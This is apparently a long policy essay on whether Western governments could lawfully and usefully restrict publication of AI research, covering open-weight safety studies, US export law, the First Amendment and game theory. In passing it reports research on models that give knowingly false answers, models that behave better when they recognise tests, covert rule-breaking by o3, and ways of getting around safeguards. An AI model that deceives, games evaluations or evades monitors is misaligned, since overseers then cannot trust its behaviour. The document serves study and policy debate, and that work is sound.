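Anyone with an account can prompt a hosted model and read its answers. This is enough to find out that a safeguard fails, but not why it fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for bomb-making instructions and threatens the model with deletion. If the model complies, the tester still doesn't know which parts of it were responsible or how to repair them.

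A researcher who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, then alter some of them and see whether the answer changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that testers can also use the same tools as attackers. One such tool is fine-tuning, or further training on new data, which can remove a safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers tests of malicious fine-tuning necessary for judging the worst that an open model could do.

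In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights of open models. Researchers fine-tuned a model in about 67% of these papers and examined a model's internals in 27%. In one paper, they designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. Researchers studying closed models did almost nothing except send prompts. None of the closed-model papers in the main sample involved fine-tuning, and a separate search found only eight that did.

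Miller and colleagues studied 258 papers from all kinds of language-model research. They chose only papers that needed model weights, so their figures can't show what share of safety research needs weights. They also note that when a company retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it.

### What researchers learned from open weights

Chinese censorship has given safety researchers an unusually good way to test lie detectors. The test requires a model that gives a false answer despite having the correct information. Researchers usually train a model to lie, but a lie planted for an experiment may be easier to detect than one that comes from ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen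 protests but sometimes answer correctly.

The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Three methods most reliably produced truthful answers: giving the model plain text to continue instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers first, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Asking the model to judge its own answers worked well for detecting false ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was an alternative that used less compute. No method eliminated all the false answers.

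Several of these methods would also work through a hosted service, since a customer can put examples in a prompt or ask a model to check itself. Fine-tuning and the probe needed deeper access, so having the weights let the researchers compare these more invasive methods with the simple ones.

Other researchers have looked for character traits inside models. They run a model with instructions to show a trait, run it again with instructions to avoid it, and subtract the second run's average activations from the first's. If adding the result, called a persona vector, to the model's activations strengthens the trait, the vector evidently influences behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers found seven such vectors, including ones for sycophancy and hallucination, in one Qwen and one Llama model.

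*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which Anthropic researchers co-wrote, extends this work to 275 roles a model can play. It identifies a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. The researchers needed access to the models' internals, so they studied Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The roles' scores on this direction correlated at more than 0.92 across the three models, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one company's training. But none of the three was a frontier model, and the result may not hold for the models most people use.

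Some safety questions can't be answered from a model's final weights alone. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's main training. This was possible because Ai2, the American non-profit that makes OLMo-3, publishes intermediate versions of the model. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) reports that other researchers used OLMo-3's training data to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Chinese open-weight models would be poor substitutes in this kind of research because they come without their training data.

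Chinese models are already important for research that needs only weights. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 open models, 14 of them from the Qwen3 family. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that *WIRED* analyzed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found that Qwen models featured in over 60 papers by US authors. That count covers all AI research, and nobody seems to have made a similar one for safety papers.

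An American ban on releasing weights would not end this work, because researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded and could get new ones from China. But the newest models they could inspect would increasingly be Chinese, and experiments on Qwen may reveal less about how Claude or GPT behaves than experiments on an American model would. Closed developers would also lose something because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), they frequently adopt safety techniques that others developed on open models.

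A ban limited to the largest models would do less damage. Casademunt and colleagues chose models that fit on a single chip, and most of the open models in Miller's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Few university groups could run a model with 2 trillion parameters. But such a ban would keep academics working on models well below the frontier, and some dangerous behaviour may not appear in those models.

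### What the laboratories publish and leave out

Several developers have said they would treat safety research differently from other work. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. MIRI went further in 2018 and decided to keep most of its new research private by default, even though the research was meant to improve safety.

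Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic treated safety as research and published it, but did not publish how it trained its best models or designed its products. He added that he had received special assurances and did not know whether others would get the same.

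This policy can produce informative papers that outsiders can't fully check. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better because of it. Outsiders can read about the method and the tests but can't download the versions of o3 from before and after the training, repeat the training with one change, or look inside the model to see how much of the improvement came from recognising tests.

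Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. She argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. Companies also report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the model to do well on those tests. To judge that, they would need to know what the training rewarded and how closely it resembled the tests, and these are among the training details that companies protect.

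Competitors also suffer from the missing detail. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the evaluation organisation METR, often talks to company researchers who read other companies' papers and risk reports to learn how to train or monitor models safely. These documents usually lack the practical detail that would make them most useful. Companies have tried to share such evidence privately, but Cotra writes that this is very difficult. Even METR, which wants to publish as much evidence as it can, withheld its prompts and code when it reported on the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

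A company could let selected outsiders examine a closed model in more depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators can still only send prompts and read answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that companies hesitate to give more access because someone who can see activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. The company can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or having evaluators work on site.

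Giving evaluators deeper access does not settle who decides what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. In October, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person said that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

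Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. A government restriction on training methods would strengthen the case for such cuts.

### The blocked paper on ChatGPT

DeepMind reportedly suppressed a safety paper that contained none of its own secrets. The paper, which the Financial Times mentioned in April 2025, described weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind worried about appearing hostile, according to ITdaily.

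DeepMind replied that it follows a responsible-disclosure policy for security flaws, according to the joshuaberkowitz.us blog summary *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*. Under such policies, researchers tell the affected company about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. DeepMind also said that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its rules had changed.

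The policy and the report could both be accurate, since a company can publish most papers on security flaws and still block one for diplomatic reasons. DeepMind had published such work before. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a paper by researchers from DeepMind and several universities on how to make ChatGPT output text it had memorised. Carlini co-wrote the paper. When he left DeepMind, a month before the Financial Times story, he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, but he described no individual cases.

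It is not publicly known whether DeepMind told OpenAI about the flaw privately. If it did, OpenAI could have fixed ChatGPT, but other developers would not have learned to check their models for the same flaw. The case also shows that a company's promise to publish safety work does not guarantee publication if its reviewers can block a paper for other reasons.

### Safety findings that improve models

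The argument against exempting all safety research from restriction is that such research can also make AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives examples of safety goals that can have them, including making models more truthful and modelling what users want.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these answers.

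The method trains a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score. If outputs A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so if A leads by 2 points, that chance is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce outputs with higher scores.

OpenAI applied the method to its language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. By that measure, a technique from safety research improved the model more than making it 135 times larger did. But the raters were judging how well each model followed instructions, which GPT-3 had not been specially trained to do, and the method lowered scores on some standard tests. According to *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*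 (2023), other researchers found that a model trained to be helpful and harmless beat its base model on nearly all evaluations.

Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes the second view. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so in some sense it already has the ability. Training that raises the rate to 70% may add no ability, but it turns an unreliable model into a useful product. The same view implies that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the knowledge behind them, which is one reason outsiders want to test models by fine-tuning them.

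Critics argue that RLHF made chatbots commercially attractive and so brought forward the investment and competition that followed ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, replied in 2023 that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with more sudden progress later. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without RLHF, and the evidence does not settle the question.

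Later researchers recognised the problem in their own work. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a simpler alternative to RLHF that improved safety with no significant change in capabilities. It warns that an easier method could still make chatbots more usable, increase the hype around them and attract investment. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) aims to help alignment research by improving human feedback, but notes that better reward models could also speed up AI in general.

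### Could a rule exempt safety work?

*X-Risk Analysis* recommends that researchers report a project's effect on capabilities alongside its effect on safety. A government could use the balance between the two to decide which work to exempt from the restriction, but officials would have to predict that balance before publication. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and officials could hardly have foreseen that the same approach would later help train ChatGPT.

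The side effects of restriction depend on the type of research, so it would be much easier to write an exemption for some types than for anything called "safety".

| Type of safety work | What outsiders need | Likely help to a rival's capabilities | Could a rule exempt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of flaws in released models | Steps to reproduce the flaw | Small | Yes, after time for a fix |
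| Tests and incident reports | Prompts, settings and failed runs | Usually small | Mostly |
| Studies of a model's internals | Code and weights | Usually small | Yes, but it also needs available weights |
| Methods for monitoring AI agents | How the monitor works and what it misses | Small | Mostly, though some details could help agents evade it |
| Training that shapes behaviour | The full recipe | Sometimes large | Only case by case |

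Restricting training methods, the last row, would cause the most trouble, because they are what other developers most need to build safer models. If a paper reports that a method reduced deception but leaves out the data and settings, it helps rivals less, but safety researchers also have much less to check or copy.

Partial release is sometimes possible. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, includes a promise to release its harmless materials but withholds the sensitive ones. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, says researchers can also share work first with trusted experts, release it in stages, or wait until another group is close to publishing something similar. Waiting suits a unilateral restriction well, because secrecy loses most of its value once a rival such as DeepSeek is about to publish the same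 method.

Disclosing flaws in AI is harder than disclosing ordinary software bugs. A researcher who finds a bug in Windows can tell Microsoft. Partnership on AI points out that no single company can issue a fix for a technique that makes convincing fake videos, and that warning everyone who could help may spread the technique. The organisation also warns that a company could present secrecy as responsibility when it is really protecting intellectual property. If safety research were exempt from the restrictions, companies would also be tempted to describe capabilities research as safety work.

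### Do Chinese laboratories use Western safety research?

Chinese developers use methods that came partly from Western safety research. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a final round of training with reward models to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 describes using direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF that Stanford researchers published in 2023. But these methods also make products more pleasant to use, so even a company that cares little about safety has good commercial reasons to adopt them.

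There is much less evidence about methods that mainly improve safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) searched developers' reports for technical safeguards and found none in Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5. Z.ai may have used some without reporting them, and the paper also found none in reports from South Korean and British developers. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models without safety evaluations comparable to those for a similar model released weeks earlier.

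Other evidence suggests that some Chinese developers are paying more attention to safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks Alibaba's Qwen3-Next among the three safest open model families it tested, and finds that Alibaba and Z.ai put more emphasis on safety in 2025. But it places ByteDance's Seed-OSS and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 among the three most vulnerable. The study used an Alibaba model to judge whether answers were safe, which might favour Alibaba's other models. None of this shows whether the improvements came from Western papers, Chinese research or China's rules on content.

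A safety method reduces the total risk more if rival laboratories use it too. Suppose one American and one Chinese laboratory each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance of at least one failure is 19%. If a new safety method halves the risk for any laboratory that uses it, that chance falls to 14.5% when only the American laboratory uses it and to under 10% when both do.

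Publication could also speed up AI development and leave both laboratories less time to prepare. In this example, publishing would still be safer unless the lost time raised each laboratory's risk from 5% to more than about 7.5%. A method for monitoring agents is unlikely to raise the risk that much, but a training method that makes models much more useful might. If the Chinese laboratory ignored the paper, publication would not make its systems safer, and any speed-up would add to the risk.

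## Can a Western government lawfully restrict publication?

A company can keep its own research private for almost any reason, but a government needs a law authorizing it to stop other people from publishing. In the United States, any such rule must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American officials can already control a good deal of unpublished AI knowledge, but they have much less power over knowledge that somebody wants to publish.

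### What export law covers

Classification hardly applies to private laboratories, because US officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Export law is the likelier tool. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Department of Commerce require licences for exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

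The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, make or use a product. An email or a conversation can therefore be an export. Only some exports need a licence, depending on whether the control list names the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The list has no general entry for methods of training language models.

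Published information falls outside the regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines this as technology or software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Information counts as published if it is on a public website, in a library or presented at an open conference. A manuscript qualifies even before publication when its author sends it to a journal editor, a conference organiser or a foreign co-author, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. An American researcher can therefore send a draft paper about a new attention method to a co-author at Tsinghua University without a licence.

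A second exclusion covers fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Company research can qualify, but according to the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a result comes under the export rules once its owner decides to keep it proprietary. The Commerce Department therefore has more power over a Google DeepMind trade secret than over the same idea in a DeepMind paper, and DeepMind can end that power by publishing the idea.

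| What the American developer does | Treatment under the export rules |
|---|---|
| Posts a paper, code or weights for anyone to download | Outside the rules, with exceptions for some encryption software and gun-making files |
| Sends a draft to a foreign reviewer before publication | Outside the rules |
| Sends a secret training recipe abroad | Covered; the need for a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and use |
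| Explains the recipe to a foreign colleague in California | Covered, as an export to the colleague's country |
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | Disputed since June 2026 |

The present rules would also allow a voluntary scheme like Gregory Breit's in 1940, in which physicists sent him their papers on fission. Researchers who choose to submit a paper for government review keep the exclusion if they release the paper in line with the review.

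China's October draft contains a similar exclusion for technology that is already public. The American exclusions are regulations, so Commerce could narrow them without a new statute. It has already made two exceptions: it still controls some published encryption software and files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. A third exception, for model weights or certain training methods, would be easy to write. The 2018 Act frees Commerce from most of the usual duties to consult the public and defend its reasoning in court, so challengers would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

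### Does it matter that China has the same thing?

Foreign availability is the idea that an export control does little if buyers can get the same item from other countries. According to the 2018 Act's statement of policy, unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective at keeping users from getting them, and the government should limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. An American ban on publishing a technique that DeepSeek has already published would be a control of this kind. But the passage is guidance, and a government can nearly always name a specific interest for the ban to protect.

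Before imposing a new control on an emerging technology, officials must consider three factors under the Act: how far the technology has developed abroad, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025) applies these tests to AI in *AI Export Controls*, an article in a Berkeley law journal. She concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. She also finds that courts usually uphold the government's export decisions, so a company that challenged how officials weighed the factors would probably lose.

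The regulations also set out a formal procedure for judging foreign availability. The foreign item must actually be available to the country in question from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. A published technique meets the quantity requirement because one paper can serve every laboratory in China. Quality is harder to judge. To decide whether Moonshot's hybrid linear attention is an adequate substitute for an unpublished American method, officials would need to train models with both.

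A president can also set aside the foreign-availability test. When Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control in 1996, he declared that exports could harm the country even where comparable foreign products existed, and he ordered that the foreign-availability rules not apply to encryption.

### A rule that spared open weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, was the first general American control on model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training had used more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Published weights were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even above the compute threshold, according to the trade-law firm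 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The second exemption turned foreign availability into a moving threshold. Each time any developer, American or Chinese, released a stronger open model, weaker closed models would become exempt from export controls. How far the threshold moved would depend on how officials measured power. An efficient Chinese model might match a closed American one on tests after using less than a tenth of the training compute. Its release would exempt the American model if officials judged power by test scores, but not if they judged it by compute.

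Commerce explained that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for now. The framework's security rules for foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also distinguished theft from publication. Operators with special authorisation had to guard advanced weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the highest level of confidentiality. The rules ended with a statement that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

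*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the framework for leaving most open development outside the controls. A laboratory might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including people in Beijing. There was some logic to this, because the leading American laboratories had strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights private, and the rule was meant to stop theft and quiet transfers. It would not have stopped a developer that chose to publish.

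The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, saying the rule stifled innovation. Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as gone, while a piece in Tech Policy Press describes the entry for weights as one that still exists but is unenforced. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

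### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce imposed the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by sending the company an "is informed" letter rather than writing a general rule. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and led the company to withdraw both models worldwide.

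Officials had acted after an American company warned them that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. The US government lifted the controls a few days later, once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

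The episode concerned access to two hosted models. Anthropic had not published their weights and was not trying to, and the controls did not stop it from publishing papers. The episode is still the best recent evidence of how the government might act against a laboratory when it is in a hurry to do so.

Commerce cited two powers. The first, from the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows it to require a licence when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that nobody had previously used these powers to cover every foreign person. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they never received the underlying technology or source code.

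The government's best answer is that access makes distillation possible. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that this possibility should not count, because export rules already disregard a similar one. The rules treat source code, which programmers can read, differently from object code, which a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The argument is convincing as a reading of the existing rules. The essay's suggestion that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software is weaker, because a customer who pays to ask Fable questions never gets a copy of it to pass on.

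An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended about a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. By then, Commerce had kept two products off the world market for more than two weeks without first having to defend its legal theory in court.

Commerce would have a stronger case against a laboratory that wanted to send unreleased weights or a secret training recipe to a particular foreign company, since both are much more clearly technology than a chatbot's answer. It is unsettled whether a letter could also forbid a laboratory from posting the same file publicly. Posting would normally take the file outside the regulations, so Commerce would have to claim control over the act of publication itself.

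Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), argues that the June order did little for security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. In British government tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. Mythos had succeeded more often, but the example shows that a control aimed at one company can fail if another company in the same country sells a substitute.

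The government has since relied on an unpublished, voluntary framework for reviewing new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If officials used such a system to discourage papers, they would face a further limit. In a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the government dislikes. Officials may still try to persuade companies, but a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to tell persuasion from coercion.

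### Papers and prior restraint

American courts presume that prior restraints, orders that stop people from speaking rather than punish them afterwards, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that they could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

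A research paper is plainly speech. A paper describing how to cut training compute by 40% might advance a Chinese laboratory by a few months, which would be a real setback for American policy but far from immediate and irreparable damage. The government would have a better case against a paper with instructions for making a dangerous virus. The techniques that supporters of restriction most want to withhold are therefore among the hardest to suppress by court order.

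The government once obtained such an order against a technical article. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons design as secret no matter who works it out. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case. No law like the Atomic Energy Act exists for AI.

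The government has more freedom to restrict publication by people who work for it. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. The Commerce or Energy Department could similarly make review a condition of a research contract, and a laboratory that objected could decline the money. The richest AI companies depend little on federal research grants, so such a condition would affect universities more than the companies with the most valuable techniques.

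### Are code and weights speech?

The cryptography cases of the 1990s came closest to deciding whether the government can license the publication of software. The State Department let anyone export a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but blocked the export of a disk containing the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected a First Amendment challenge to that decision, reasoning that the government was regulating the code because of what the code could do.

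Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. They struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, because the rules set officials no clear standards or firm deadline and gave applicants no proper recourse to a court. The full court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

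Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government's interest in what the code does also counts. A year later a third court accepted that a program that unlocked DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's function. In such cases, courts require the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and limits no more speech than necessary.

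Model weights are harder than source code to defend as speech, because nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transferring weights regulates what the weights do, and that courts have upheld such limits even on source code, which is far more expressive.

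Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are a form of pure speech because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the toughest test, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest effective means. The argument is easier to accept for a model's output than for the model file itself.

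No court has settled the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Since a 1965 film censorship case, the US Supreme Court has required licensing systems for speech to provide prompt decisions and quick access to a judge, and to require the censor to justify any restriction. A licensing system for model weights that met these conditions would be slower to enforce than the letter to Anthropic, but more likely to last.

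Under either test, a government that restricts publication while rivals do not would have to explain what the restriction achieves. If anyone can download a Chinese model of equal strength, a judge may doubt that suppressing the American one protects the country. Officials applying export law can weigh foreign availability and dismiss it, but in a First Amendment case it is evidence that a restriction suppresses speech for little benefit. The government would have its strongest case for restricting the weights of models well ahead of any Chinese model, where withholding would also have the most effect.

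Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Those rulings include the speech cases and a 2024 decision that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. After that decision, the Commerce Department could not count on a court to accept its view that "export" includes answering a foreigner's question.

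US sanctions law gives the government little power to restrict publication. It lets the president block many dealings with foreigners, but the Berman Amendment bars him from using it to restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Research papers easily fit that description, and one litigant has already argued that Fable's answers do too.

### What officials can control after release

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious are physical. The largest models need dozens of AI chips, and officials can license chips even when everyone has the weights. Officials can also control what stays private after a release, such as an improved version for a foreign army or technical help from the developer's engineers.

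Controlling downloads would be a poor substitute for restricting publication. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. A single approved user could also share the file with others. There is even less to control with a published training method, since readers need no further help from its author. Officials could then control only the chips needed to apply it.

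### Europe and Britain

European export rules likewise exclude information in the public domain. They also exclude "basic scientific research", but define it as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim. Most research on efficiency techniques has a practical aim, so before publication it may get less protection than in the United States, where the main question is whether researchers intend to publish freely.

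EU member states issue the licences and can add national controls for reasons of public security, so France could restrict unpublished techniques while Germany did not. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, the European Commission can order its developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, though the order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

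Britain's Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication and making information available to the public. A minister may interfere with these activities only as far as necessary. The government has more power over private deals. In 2022 it used an investment-security law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, but it did not restrict what the university's scientists could publish.

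European human rights law permits some prior restraints for national security, but publication elsewhere weakens the case for them. In the 1980s, Britain obtained court orders against newspapers that wanted to report the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the orders up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but ruled that keeping them in force afterwards violated freedom of expression because the secrets were already public. A British ban on publishing a method that DeepSeek had already published would invite the same objection.

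### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power when it wrote to Anthropic. The bill concerns access, so it would not restrict research papers.

Other proposals would restrict research exchange with China directly. In 2025 the House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its defence bill. The Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, but the final law left it out. Senator Josh Hawley's broader bill of January 2025 would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and forbid American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime, which would deprive American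 laboratories of the main advantage they have while China publishes openly. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

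## What coordination would make restriction work?

A Western law would leave Chinese laboratories free to publish, so its value depends largely on what they and their government do in response.

### Publish or withhold

Suppose the West and China each decide whether to publish one kind of research, such as efficiency techniques. If both publish, each side scores zero. Four quantities determine the other scores:

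- c is what a side loses by withholding, such as outside improvements, recruits and foreign users.
- g₁ is what it gains by withholding while the other side publishes.
- g₂ is what it gains by withholding when the other side withholds too.
- r is what it loses when the other side withholds, mainly papers it can no longer read.

g₂ is normally larger than g₁, because a secret is worth less when someone else publishes a substitute. A side that withholds alone scores g₁ − c, and a side that publishes alone scores −r. If both withhold, each scores g₂ − c − r. The table uses the invented values c = 2, g₁ = 1, g₂ = 5 and r = 1 for both sides, and gives the West's score first.

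| | China publishes | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| West publishes | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| West withholds | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the West withholds alone, it scores −1, which is worse than if both sides published or both withheld. This holds whenever g₁ is smaller than both c and g₂ − r. Neither side wants to go first, but each would withhold if it were confident enough that the other would. The probability it would need to assign to the other side withholding is (c − g₁)/(g₂ − g₁), or 25% here. If the loss from withholding, c, were 3 instead of 2, it would need 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the other side can be enough to get both to withhold.

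Mutual secrecy can also persist when both sides would do better if both published. This happens if g₂ lies between c and c + r, because each side then stays silent as long as the other does.

If c exceeds both gains for one side, that side always does better by publishing. China may be in this position, because its laboratories use open releases to win foreign users, investors and recruits. If c were 6 for China, it would score −2 when both sides withheld and −1 if it published while the West withheld. China would therefore publish whatever the West did, and the West would do best to publish too. The West could offer China something in return for withholding, such as licences for better chips. But China would need more than 2 points to prefer the deal to open publication, and the West would gain only 2 from it.

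For some research, such as methods of attacking computers, the other side's silence makes a country safer, so r is negative. With c = 2, g₁ = 0, g₂ = 1 and r = −3, both sides prefer mutual silence (2 each) to mutual publication (0 each), but each does best by publishing alone (3). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise is not enough and an agreement needs penalties. Researchers disagree about whether the wider AI race has this form. RAND published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues the opposite.

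### What published models assume

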